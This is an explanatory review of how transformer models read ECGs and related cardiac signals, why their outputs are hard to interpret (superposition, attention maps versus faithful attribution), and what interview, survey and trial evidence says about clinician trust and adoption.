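# Interpretability of transformer models for ECG and other cardiac signals, and its effect on clinician trust and adoption

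## How does a transformer read an ECG, and what makes its answer hard to explain?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to establish why a model gives the answers it does. In cardiology, it mostly concerns models that read the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin. The test is cheap and painless, and clinicians in the United States record more than 100 million ECGs a year, according to *A foundational vision transformer improves diagnostic performance for electrocardiograms* (Vaid, Jiang and colleagues, 2023).

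Neural networks can now detect disorders of rhythm and conduction from an ECG, as well as some conditions that no cardiologist can reliably see on the trace. Many of the newer networks are transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer converts the recording into a very large collection of numbers and computes a probability from them, without producing a reason that a doctor could read.

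### What the trace shows

A standard ECG consists of twelve simultaneous traces, called leads. Each lead shows the same heartbeats from a different angle. Six (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) come from electrodes on the limbs, and six (V1 to V6) from electrodes across the chest. A routine recording lasts ten seconds.

Every normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of waves on the ECG. The sequence starts with the P wave, a small bump that marks the activation of the atria, the heart's two upper chambers. The impulse then passes slowly through a relay between the upper and lower chambers. This delay is part of the PR interval, which runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex. The QRS complex is a tall, narrow spike that marks the activation of the ventricles, the two lower chambers that do most of the pumping. The trace then runs roughly flat for a moment (the ST segment)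 and rises into the T wave as the ventricles recover electrically.

Cardiologists diagnose by measuring and inspecting these parts. A PR interval longer than 200 milliseconds means first-degree atrioventricular block, in which the impulse still gets through, but late. A QRS complex of 120 milliseconds or more, with a characteristic shape, means bundle branch block. One of the two fast pathways into the ventricles has failed, so the impulse spreads slowly through ordinary muscle on that side. An ST segment well above the baseline in neighbouring leads points to ST-elevation myocardial infarction, a heart attack in which part of the muscle has suddenly lost its blood supply.

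Some cardiac models take other signals as well. A photoplethysmogram (PPG) is a recording of the pulse made by an optical sensor, often in a watch or finger clip, that tracks changes in blood volume under the skin. An electronic stethoscope can store heart sounds as a waveform. These sounds are mainly the valves closing and the murmurs of turbulent blood. Both signals come from the heart's mechanical work, whereas the ECG records the electrical events that trigger it.

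### From voltages to tokens

*Cardiac health assessment across scenarios and devices using a multimodal foundation model* (Gu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presented a transformer called the cardiac sensing foundation model (CSFM). Developers train a foundation model on a large body of recordings, mostly without diagnostic labels, and then adapt it to many tasks. CSFM is a convenient example because a second group, Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik (2026), has since examined the inside of a six-layer version in *CADENCE*.

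To prepare a ten-second, twelve-lead ECG for a transformer, software might first resample it to 250 voltages per second, clean each lead and rescale it to a common mean and spread. It then cuts each lead into 100 pieces, each lasting 100 milliseconds and holding 25 voltages. Each piece becomes one token, the unit on which a transformer works, so the twelve leads give 1,200 tokens. The cuts fall at fixed times rather than at the boundaries of the waves that cardiologists name. A normal QRS complex lasts a little under 100 milliseconds, so one token may contain all of it and the next beat's QRS may straddle two.

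The model then turns the 25 voltages of each piece into a list of 768 numbers:

$$x_{j,k} = W s_{j,k} + c_j + t_k$$

Here $s_{j,k}$ is the piece at time position $k$ in lead $j$, and $W$ is a grid of weights that converts 25 numbers into 768. The other two terms are lists of 768 numbers that mark which lead the piece came from and when it occurred. Without them the model could not distinguish a spike in V1 from the same spike in V6. The model also adds a class token, which contains no signal and collects information about the whole recording.

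All of these lists then go through six layers, each built around an operation called self-attention. Each layer turns every token's list into three new lists, called a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of all the tokens and gives closer matches larger weights. The token's update is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight, as Han, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Foundation Models in Electrocardiogram*. The layer does this for every token at once and then passes each result through the layer's own small neural network.

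A convolutional network, the older standard for ECG models, slides small filters along the signal and combines neighbouring points first. A transformer uses self-attention, which can connect distant parts of a recording in a single step. Vaid and colleagues give the example of S1Q3T3, a pattern that combines a deep S wave in lead I with a Q wave and an inverted T wave in lead III. A model that relates only adjacent regions may miss it.

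This mixing makes the model's answer harder to explain. After one layer, the list for a piece of QRS in V1 already contains information from P waves, other beats and other leads. After six layers, the list's position in the sequence no longer guarantees that its numbers describe that tenth of a second. Each layer also puts out 921,600 numbers for the signal tokens alone, compared with the 30,000 voltages in the original recording.

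### Training on hidden signal

Pretraining determines what the 768 numbers represent, and nobody chooses their meanings in advance. CSFM was pretrained to fill in missing data. Gu and colleagues removed 75 percent of the signal tokens at random, so only 300 of 1,200 entered the six layers, and a second, smaller network reconstructed the missing pieces. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the squared difference between the true and reconstructed voltages, counting only the hidden pieces. When a recording came with a written report, the researchers also hid half of the report's tokens for the model to restore. The data came from about 1.7 million people in the United States and Brazil.

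To reconstruct a missing QRS complex in V1, a model needs the timing of the beats, the shape of the patient's other QRS complexes and the usual relation between V1 and its neighbouring leads. The method works because much of this information is also useful for diagnosis. But the training objective rewards only good reconstruction. It does not favour a model that stores the PR interval in one number and the heart rate in another over a model that spreads both across hundreds of numbers.

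Adapting the model to a diagnosis is a small step by comparison. The developers attach an extra layer to the class token's final list of numbers, train it on labelled examples, and either freeze the rest of the model or adjust its weights slightly. Gu and colleagues did this for 44 diagnostic classes in PTB-XL, a public German collection of ECGs, and for false alarms in intensive care, using ECG and PPG together. On the false-alarm task, CSFM reached an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.967, against 0.931 for the best conventional network. AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

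The attached layer is easy to inspect because it mostly multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up. But the weights are hard to interpret because the inputs aren't labeled with what they represent.

*ECG-InterpBench* (Duan, 2026) compared CSFM with five other ECG foundation models. The six models differ in how they divide the signal and what they were trained to do, but all use 768 numbers per position in the layers compared. CSFM has six layers, and the others have twelve.

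### Why the numbers cannot simply be read off

An obvious way to find out what a model has picked up is to search the 768 numbers for the one that stands for, say, right bundle branch block. Duan and colleagues carried out that search on about 15,000 ECGs that they had kept apart for testing. For each of 16 findings they looked for the single number that best separated recordings with the finding from recordings without it. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all 768 numbers together. The results for the sixth layer include these:

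| Finding | Best single number (AUROC) | All 768 numbers (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Sinus bradycardia (slow but regular rhythm) | 0.957 | 0.990 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.910 | 0.973 |
| Left bundle branch block | 0.891 | 0.984 |
| Right bundle branch block | 0.797 | 0.980 |
| Inferior infarct (damage to the heart's lower wall) | 0.642 | 0.896 |

Right bundle branch block can be identified almost perfectly from the whole list of numbers, but only moderately well from the best single number. If anything, this comparison favors the single numbers, because the researchers picked each best one using the same test recordings they scored it on. The way the information is distributed across the list also changes from layer to layer. The best single number for right bundle branch block scored 0.872 in the fifth layer and 0.797 in the sixth, while the score for the full list hardly changed.

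Left ventricular hypertrophy (0.853) and low QRS voltage (0.870) have the lowest scores for the full list among the 16 findings. Both depend on the absolute height of the trace, and rescaling each lead at the start removes that information. This is probably part of the reason for the low scores, though the study did not test it.

A transformer spreads one clinical fact over many numbers, or units, and each unit also responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. The usual explanation, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) sets out for transformers in general, is that a network has to represent many more features than it has units, so it assigns each feature a direction across several units instead of a unit of its own. Researchers call this superposition.

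Suppose a network represents three findings with only two numbers. Finding A is (1, 0), finding B is (−0.5, 0.87) and finding C is (−0.5, −0.87), which can be drawn as three arrows at equal angles. Someone who reads only the first number and sees −0.5 cannot tell B from C. Both numbers together identify the finding, as long as only one is present. If B and C occur together, they add up to (−1, 0), which matches none of the three. A network can tolerate such overlaps when most combinations are rare, and it can then represent a third finding without a third number. With 768 numbers, it could fit in far more additional findings, but this would also make the numbers much harder to interpret one by one.

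According to the same account, units with a single clear meaning can sit in the same layer as polysemantic ones, perhaps because frequent or important features get their own units. The high score for sinus bradycardia shows only that some number tracks slow rhythms. That number could also track other things, so it may not be a unit with a single meaning.

The linear probe shows that a fact is present somewhere in the list, but it does not locate the fact in a form a person could name or show whether the diagnosis layer uses it. Because of this gap, Duan and colleagues trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list in more readable units.

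### Diagnoses with and without a visible sign

How much this matters depends on the task. In atrial fibrillation, the atria quiver instead of contracting in step. A fine, irregular ripple replaces the P waves, and the QRS complexes arrive at irregular intervals. In right bundle branch block, the QRS complex is wide and usually has a second upward peak in V1. If a model reports either condition, a cardiologist can look at the trace and confirm or reject the answer. The cardiologist can also judge an explanation, because cardiologists agree on where to look and what should be there.

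The ECG of a patient with a weak left ventricle is often abnormal in some way, but Vaid and colleagues note that no clear guidelines exist for recognising the condition from an ECG. Cardiologists instead measure the ventricle's strength with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. The scan gives the ejection fraction, which is the share of the blood in the ventricle that leaves with each beat, and a value of 40 percent or less defines one major form of heart failure. Echocardiography is also the main test for structural heart disease in general, according to *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*.

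Models can detect a low ejection fraction from an ECG, even though human readers have no rule for doing so. *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* (2026) describes a self-supervised model that reached an AUROC of 0.990 on data from its home institution across 77 conditions that clinicians read from the ECG. For an ejection fraction of 40 percent or less, it reached a lower but still high 0.926.

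An ultrasound scan can show whether a model's prediction of low ejection fraction is right, but cardiology has no standard for checking an explanation of that prediction. Vaid and colleagues produced heat maps for HeartBEiT, a transformer that reads the ECG as an image. The maps mark the regions with the most influence on a prediction. For ST-elevation infarction, the map highlighted the ST segments, where textbooks say the evidence lies. For low ejection fraction, it highlighted the QRS complexes. The researchers took this as a sign that the model attends to the underlying mechanism, because the QRS complex reflects the activation of the ventricles.

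Textbooks support the first reading, but the second is an explanation made to fit the map. The QRS complex is the largest feature in most leads, and many ventricular disorders could justify a highlight there. If the map had marked the T waves instead, it would have been just as easy to explain the highlight as a sign of abnormal recovery.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Faithfulness and plausibility are easy to confuse. An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it matches what the model computed, and *plausible* to the extent that it matches what a clinician would expect to see.

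A model can score well by detecting a signal that has nothing to do with the heart. For example, a hospital's ambulance crews might all use one brand of portable ECG machine, which leaves a faint electrical hum on the trace. If most patients who arrive with an ambulance ECG are having a heart attack, a model trained on these recordings could reach a high score by detecting the hum. A heat map for one of its predictions might still mark the ST segments, if the method used to make the map favours certain parts of the waveform whatever the model does. A cardiologist would find that map convincing, even though it misrepresents what the model relies on. A map that marked the flat stretches between beats, where the hum is easiest to detect, would look like nonsense but be faithful to the model. The hospital could have used it to discover the shortcut before applying the model to recordings from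 a different machine.

In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) object to trusting explanations because they look right. They tested twelve common heat-map methods on convolutional networks. After they replaced all the learned weights with random ones, heat maps from three of the methods still somewhat resembled the originals, so the resemblance did not come from training.

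Judging whether an explanation is plausible requires a clinician and an agreed sign, but testing whether it is faithful requires neither. In the invented hospital, an engineer could filter out the hum and see whether the prediction changed. A weak ventricle has no agreed ECG sign, so experiments like this on the model are the only way to check an explanation.

### Six levels of explanation

Explanations also differ in how much they contain. Arends and colleagues propose a scale with six levels for ECG models:

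| Level | Name | What the clinician receives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explainability | A prediction alone | Atrial fibrillation, 97% |
| 1 | Localization | The part of the ECG that mattered | A heat map over the P-wave region in V1 |
| 2 | Feature modulation | How a change in the ECG would alter the prediction | An artificially shorter PR interval raises the model's confidence in normal rhythm |
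| 3 | Named features | A clinical term for what mattered | ST elevation in V2 |
| 4 | Causal reasoning | Why the feature supports the diagnosis | ST elevation in the inferior leads, with matching depression elsewhere, suggests infarction |
| 5 | Expert-level explanation | Features, patient history and medical evidence combined | ST elevation and the patient's history make poor blood supply likely; without treatment, Q waves will probably develop within hours |

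Heat maps are at level 1, and they are further from level 3 than they seem. Arends and colleagues point out that a highlighted T wave could refer to the wave's height, its shape or the QT interval, which ends where the T wave ends. Counterfactuals, altered versions of a patient's ECG that would have changed the model's answer, may offer a route to levels 2 and 3 because they show what kind of change makes a difference.

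The scale ranks explanations by their content, not by how faithfully they reflect the model's computation, so a crude map at level 1 may be more faithful than a fluent paragraph at level 5. The upper levels also require medical knowledge that sometimes doesn't exist. For atrial fibrillation, a model's developers could in principle aim for level 5. For a weak ventricle, they might show that widening the QRS complex raises the predicted risk, and they could name that feature. But level 4 would require an accepted account of why the feature indicates a weak ventricle in this patient, and cardiology has no such account for many of the patterns the model may use.

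## Does opacity keep clinicians from using these models?

When clinicians have ignored a working model, they have mostly given reasons other than its opacity. The alert came at a bad moment, concerned a patient whose heart disease they already knew about, or left them unsure who should act on it. Interviews and surveys do give some support to a common argument for explaining ECG models, which is that clinicians will not use a model if they cannot see what its answers are based on.

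None of these studies followed clinicians using a transformer. The best data on use are for a convolutional network, and the larger surveys covered AI in general. The findings probably apply to transformers too, because with either kind of model the clinician sees a flag or a probability but not the computation behind it.

### Why a clinician might want reasons

When software reports a heart attack in a patient with chest pain, the doctor has to combine that result with the patient's history, the examination and the blood tests. If the doctor knows that the result is based on raised ST segments in three leads, they can look at those leads and consider other causes, such as inflammation of the sac around the heart. They can also avoid counting the same evidence twice. A doctor who has already noticed the raised ST segments learns little from a model that detected the same thing and more from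 one that detected something else, but can't tell which it was if the output is only the word "infarction".

Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom (2026), in *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, interviewed 12 physicians in Stockholm who read ECGs daily or almost daily. One said that when the stakes are high, doctors need to know "which part of the ECG it [the AI] has considered", which is the lowest level of explanation on the scale that Arends and colleagues proposed. The same physician thought complete transparency might be neither possible nor necessary, and drew a parallel with troponin, a blood marker of damage to heart muscle. Another would accept an unexplained result for a blood marker of inflammation, but wanted firmer evidence than an AI's suggestion before accepting a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation.

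None of the 12 participants had used an AI model for ECGs at work, so they were judging something hypothetical. The first four referred the other eight, who may share their views.

A model's reasons probably matter most when the clinician disagrees with it. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* reports a survey of 61 cardiologists about ultrasound scans of the heart under stress, not ECGs. If an AI tool contradicted their diagnosis of coronary disease, they would want to be 69 percent confident in it, on average, before taking no further action. The figure was 65 percent if the tool reported disease that they had not found. Disagreement therefore tends to create work, and an explanation might settle some disagreements faster. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, the report of a hospital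 trial, argues in its discussion that weighing a black-box recommendation against one's own judgment takes time and can delay decisions, but the trial did not measure this.

### Accuracy before explanation

Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 23 UK clinicians between December 2023 and April 2024. The group included cardiologists, emergency doctors, anaesthetists, intensive care doctors, general practitioners and junior doctors. The interviewers asked about the automated readings that ECG machines already produce, then showed the clinicians a new visual aid and asked about future AI.

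Most of the clinicians did not trust current automated ECG readings. They called the readings "wildly inaccurate" and "dangerous", and some had learned in training to ignore them. One junior doctor described the terror of seeing an automated diagnosis of ST-elevation infarction on a trace where the doctor could find no sign of one.

This distrust has a basis. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which 39 percent of automatic readings were wrong and a 2022 study in which the error rate for ST-elevation infarction was 26.5 percent. Conventional ECG software applies fixed rules to measured intervals and heights, so an engineer could explain its output far more easily than a neural network's. Clinicians still distrust it, but the machine doesn't display the rules to them, and one of the UK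 interviewees called the current systems black boxes too.

The same clinicians were optimistic about future AI. Most had no strong wish to understand how an algorithm reached its decision, as long as someone could guarantee high accuracy. Some compared it with their own judgment, which also relies on instinct they could not fully explain. They said nobody has time in an emergency to reason about a computer's output. One emergency doctor said, "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less." A few disagreed and thought an explanation would expose an algorithm's weaknesses or help them reassure patients.

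The researchers defined the explainability that these clinicians turned down as the ability to comprehend fully every step by which an algorithm produces its output, a standard few doctors could meet for a blood test. The clinicians liked a more modest visual aid that the interviewers showed them. It coloured the trace according to the QT interval, the time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, with cool colours for a normal interval and warm ones for a long one. One anaesthetist said that the colour "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws", which is also a reason for caution, because that conclusion could be wrong.

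I would not read too much into the preference for accuracy over explanation. <br>

The clinicians were imagining a model with guaranteed accuracy, which no developer can offer. A published accuracy figure is an average over many patients, but a doctor has to decide about one. The researchers also recruited only a small sample, through mailing lists and word of mouth. The coloured traces came from a rule-based program, so the colours showed what the program had measured, whereas a neural network's heat map may not show what the network used.

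### What larger surveys add

*Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care* (Bouali, Domart and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 756 professionals, including 440 cardiologists, conducted between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated their confidence in AI out of 100, and scores above 60 counted as high. Among cardiologists, 64 percent had high confidence in AI for treatment decisions, and 84 percent had high confidence in AI that gave a rationale. This is probably the best survey evidence that explanations matter to cardiologists. But the question was about explanations in general, and a real explanation might be confusing or wrong.

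Only 23 percent of respondents used AI at least weekly. The share was 58 percent among those with formal AI training and 21 percent among the rest. After adjustment for age, sex, profession and workplace, respondents with training had about three times the odds of regular use, as did those involved in research. However, only 57 respondents had any training, and it may not be the cause, since people who are already enthusiastic about AI are more likely to sign up for a course. Respondents ranked training first and integration into existing work second among the things that would most help adoption.

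Many of them also seemed willing to rely on others to check the models. About 60 percent would adopt one only if guidelines endorsed it, compared with 25 percent who would do so after colleagues had used it successfully.

In July 2026, Biondi-Zoccai, Biondi-Zoccai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Perspectives Toward Artificial Intelligence Among Italian Interventional Cardiologists*, asked specialists in catheter procedures what stood in the way of AI. Respondents could choose more than one barrier:

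| Barrier | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Legal uncertainty about responsibility for errors | 45.0% |
| Poor integration with hospital systems | 34.9% |
| Cultural resistance or distrust | 29.5% |
| Insufficient training | 27.9% |
| Cost | 26.4% |
| Weak clinical evidence | 26.4% |
| Doubts about validation in real-world patients | 24.0% |

The survey didn't list opacity as a separate item, so its results don't show how opacity ranks against the other items, though some of the distrust may come from it. The most common condition for adoption, which 58.9 percent of respondents chose, was that the physician can confirm, change or disregard the AI's recommendation. Familiarity with AI was the strongest predictor of use. Only 129 people responded to 5,636 invitations, so the respondents are probably more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues.

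Where equipment is scarce, clinicians face more basic obstacles. For *Healthcare Providers’ Perceptions and Multi-Level Determinants of Adoption*, Boltena, El-Khatib and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 doctors and nurses in Ethiopia, where several hospitals are piloting an AI tool for ECGs. The clinicians' trust depended on accuracy and on local testing against expert readings, and one head nurse wanted 99 percent accuracy. The barriers they described included unreliable electricity and internet, tight budgets, lack of training and uncertainty about who is responsible for mistakes.

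*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* reports that 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that written explanations of heartbeat classifications increased their trust, and that nine said they would be comfortable using the system. The system's developers ran this small test themselves, and it did not measure whether cardiologists actually used the system.

### What clinicians did with real alerts

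The most informative data come from EAGLE, a US primary care trial at the Mayo Clinic. A convolutional network screened routine ECGs for a low ejection fraction, and clinicians received an email suggesting an echocardiogram if the result was positive. The patient's electronic record included a report that briefly described the algorithm. Clinicians who took no action received weekly reminders, according to the review *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*.

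*Clinician Adoption of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm* (Rushlow, Croghan and colleagues, 2022) compared clinicians who usually ordered an echocardiogram when the tool recommended one with those who did so less often. High adopters were those who ordered it at least 64.3 percent of the time, as Cardiovascular Business reported. Adoption varied widely, and high adopters were twice as likely to diagnose a low ejection fraction, according to the Mayo Clinic. Part of that difference is expected, because clinicians who order more scans find more cases.

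Every clinician in the comparison received alerts from the same opaque model, so opacity alone can't explain why some followed most alerts and others followed few, although some clinicians may mind it more than others. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants were more common than physicians among the high adopters, according to Fierce Biotech's *Mayo Clinic AI study finds early adopters catch more heart disease*.

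In *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, Barry (2022) looked for the reasons by interviewing 29 clinicians from the five care teams that had followed the alerts most and the five that had followed them least. Neither the interviewers nor the clinicians knew which group a team belonged to. The two groups raised much the same themes, so the complaints do not clearly distinguish users from non-users.

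Many of the complaints were about irrelevant alerts. Some alerts were for patients with known heart disease, and one clinician began to disregard them after the first couple. Another clinician received an alert for a patient with end-stage liver failure, for whom a new heart diagnosis was not the priority. That clinician also wondered whether the result was correct, and an explanation might have helped with that doubt. In most cases, though, the clinician did not need to know how the model had reached its answer. The problem was that the model used only the ECG and lacked the other information the clinician had about the patient.

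Other complaints concerned how the alerts were delivered. The emails arrived outside the record system and between appointments, so a single alert could mean an extra half-hour phone call. They went to the primary care clinician even when another department had ordered the ECG, and some recipients did not know whether they were supposed to follow up. Clinicians rarely opened the report in the patient's record after receiving the email, so few would have seen a heat map if the developers had put one there.

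A later British trial had similar trouble. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) gave 96 general practices a stethoscope that records heart sounds and a single-lead ECG. Its algorithms return a yes or no for low ejection fraction, atrial fibrillation and valve disease. The 972 users made 12,725 recordings, about 13 each. The practices did not diagnose more heart failure than 109 practices without the device. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reported that after 12 months, 70 percent of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently. According to Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, the researchers blamed extra steps in the consultation and poor links to the health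 record.

These studies did not compare uptake with and without explanations, so they can't rule out that explanations would have increased it. They do show that explanations would not have addressed the most frequent complaints.

### False alarms, cost and responsibility

Even a fairly accurate model produces many false alarms when the condition is uncommon. The share of positive results that are correct, called the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on three quantities:

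$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - p)}$$

Here $p$ is the share of patients who have the condition. Sensitivity is the share of those patients whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* reports a sensitivity of 84.5 percent and a specificity of 83.6 percent for low ejection fraction in 13,960 people, of whom 7.9 percent had the condition. Among 1,000 such people, the model would flag about 67 of the 79 with low ejection fraction and about 151 of the 921 without it, so about three in ten alarms would be correct. If 2 percent of patients had the condition, about one in ten alarms from the same model would be correct.

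Digital Health reported that two-thirds of the people the stethoscope flagged for suspected heart failure in the British trial did not have it. In *Automated Detection of Reduced Ejection Fraction Using an ECG-Enabled Digital Stethoscope*, a convolutional network for a digital stethoscope did worse, with a positive predictive value of 20.3 percent, meaning that about four in five of its positive results were wrong.

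An explanation that points to clear P waves could let a clinician dismiss a false alarm for atrial fibrillation immediately, but an alarm for a weak ventricle still requires a scan. Some false alarms for a weak ventricle may be early warnings, even though the scan looks normal at the time. Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus (2026), in *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, note that patients with a positive result and a normal ejection fraction were more likely to develop a weak ventricle later.

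In the United States, an echocardiogram can be expensive. One clinician in Barry's study described telling a patient that a test costing several thousand dollars had come back normal. Others worried about insurance coverage and delays for patients who needed the scan more urgently. In the French survey, by contrast, respondents ranked financial and policy incentives last among factors that would help adoption. How much payment matters probably depends on the health system and on who receives the bill.

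Responsibility is harder to separate from opacity, since someone who has to answer for a decision has more reason to ask what it is based on. One of the Stockholm physicians proposed treating an AI output like a laboratory result. It would arrive in the doctor's inbox and count only after the doctor had weighed it against the rest of the case and signed it. The doctor who signed would be responsible for a wrong diagnosis. This assigns responsibility without explaining the model, so the doctor would be liable for an answer they may have no way to check.

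The clinicians in EAGLE raised the lack of explanations mainly when they talked about their patients. An alert could require them to phone a patient who felt well and say that the patient might have heart failure, "because a computer said so". One clinician imagined the patient asking why such a great clinician had missed it.

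## Do attention maps show why a transformer gave its answer?

An attention map shows how a transformer moved information between parts of an ECG, but not which parts produced the answer. The maps are popular partly because the model already computes attention weights, so software only has to draw them over the trace. They would also give a doctor who has to justify an alert to a patient at least something to point to. But a piece of signal can receive a large weight and hardly affect the prediction. The best recent example involving a weak ventricle is also a map averaged over thousands of patients, so it does not show the weights for any one of them.

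### From weights to a map

Each self-attention step in a transformer follows one formula:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, with one row per token. The product $QK^{\top}$ multiplies every query with every key number by number and adds up the results, which gives one score for each pair of tokens. Longer queries and keys tend to produce larger scores, so the formula divides the scores by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a query. The softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying by $V$ gives each token a weighted sum of all the values.

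A layer runs several copies of this calculation, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) separates a head's work into two parts. The queries and keys determine which tokens the head reads from, and the values determine what it writes into the token it updates. An attention map contains only the weights, so it leaves out what the head writes.

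There are also far too many attention weights to display. A model with 1,200 signal tokens, a class token, 12 layers and 12 heads per layer produces more than 200 million for one ECG. The simplest map uses only the last layer, averages its heads and shows the class token's weight on each piece of signal. It uses the class token because that is usually the input to the diagnosis layer. But every layer mixes information between tokens, so a large weight at a QRS complex in the last layer may have little to do with the QRS complex itself.

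Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a method called attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. It averages the heads in each layer and combines the result with the identity matrix $I$, a grid with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It then multiplies the grids of all $L$ layers:

$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

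The identity matrix represents the residual connection, which adds each layer's update to a token's existing list of numbers instead of replacing it. Rollout gives the old list and the update equal weight.

Suppose a model has two layers. In the first, the token for a QRS complex attends only to the P wave before it, and the class token attends only to itself. In the second, the class token attends only to the QRS token. A last-layer map puts all the weight on the QRS complex. Rollout gives 0.25 to the P wave, 0.25 to the QRS complex and 0.5 to the class token. If the model were measuring the PR interval, the rollout map would be much more accurate than the last-layer map.

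Abnar and Zuidema tested both kinds of map on a small transformer that predicted whether the missing verb in a sentence was singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and recorded how much the prediction changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger language model that judged the sentiment of sentences, they compared the maps with a gradient-based measure of importance instead, and both correlated weakly with it (0.09 and 0.13). Rollout can therefore track importance well in one model and poorly in another, which is a good reason to test it on each new ECG model.

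### Large weights and small contributions

Rollout still uses only the weights. Suppose a model computes a score for atrial fibrillation from two tokens, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The value of the first token adds 0.1 to the score per unit of weight, and the value of the second adds 5:

| Token | Attention weight | Effect per unit of weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
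| Second | 0.1 | 5 | 0.50 |

The map would highlight the first token, although the second contributed more than five times as much. A token's value can also lower the score, but attention weights are never negative, so a map shows evidence against a diagnosis in the same colour as evidence for it.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this happens in BERT, a transformer for text. Earlier work had found that BERT gives large weights to punctuation and to the markers that separate passages. Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each weight by the size of the value it applied to and found that these tokens contributed little. For the separator markers, weight and size had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the largest weights tended to go with the smallest values. This is probably because a head's weights must add up to 1 even when no token is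 useful to it, and putting weight on a token with a tiny value barely changes the output. An ECG transformer could put large weights on the flat stretches between beats for the same reason, but none of the ECG studies discussed here checked for this.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reasonably describes rollout as a closer readout of how a transformer routes information than gradient-based methods, because it uses the same attention matrices as the model. But *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) points out that the list of numbers representing a token also depends on normalization steps and on the small neural network in each layer, which attention matrices alone cannot describe. Rollout also produces only one map per recording, so if a model reports both atrial fibrillation and an old infarct, the clinician gets the same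 map for both.

Relevance propagation addresses some of these problems by working backwards from the model's score for one diagnosis. It divides that score among the last layer's tokens according to how much each contributed. It then divides each token's share among the tokens of the previous layer, and so on back to the input. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) showed how to do this through attention layers and residual connections while keeping the total relevance constant. According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), this method outperformed attention-only maps on image and text models and produces maps specific to the predicted class.

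However, the shares depend on the rule used to divide them. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), which supplied the principle that Chefer and colleagues built on, notes that researchers had chosen earlier rules mainly by heuristics. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that most do not measure what would happen if someone changed the input.

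### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers in language processing were already arguing about whether attention explains a model's predictions before most ECG transformers existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and substantially different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested this mainly on recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. Recurrent networks are an older design that processes text word by word.

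Neither expectation held consistently. On film reviews, the correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised "was" and left the prediction practically unchanged. Randomly shuffling the weights for that review changed the output by a median of 0.006.

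One exception was recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, where shuffling the attention weights changed the positive predictions considerably. Jain and Wallace suspected that these predictions depend on a few highly indicative words and fail if the attention moves elsewhere.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention could fail this test too easily. Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights for one text at a time and kept the rest of the network fixed, although the network had learned both together. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole new networks to reproduce the original predictions with different attention. The new networks did so, but their attention differed less from the original than it did when the weights were altered directly.

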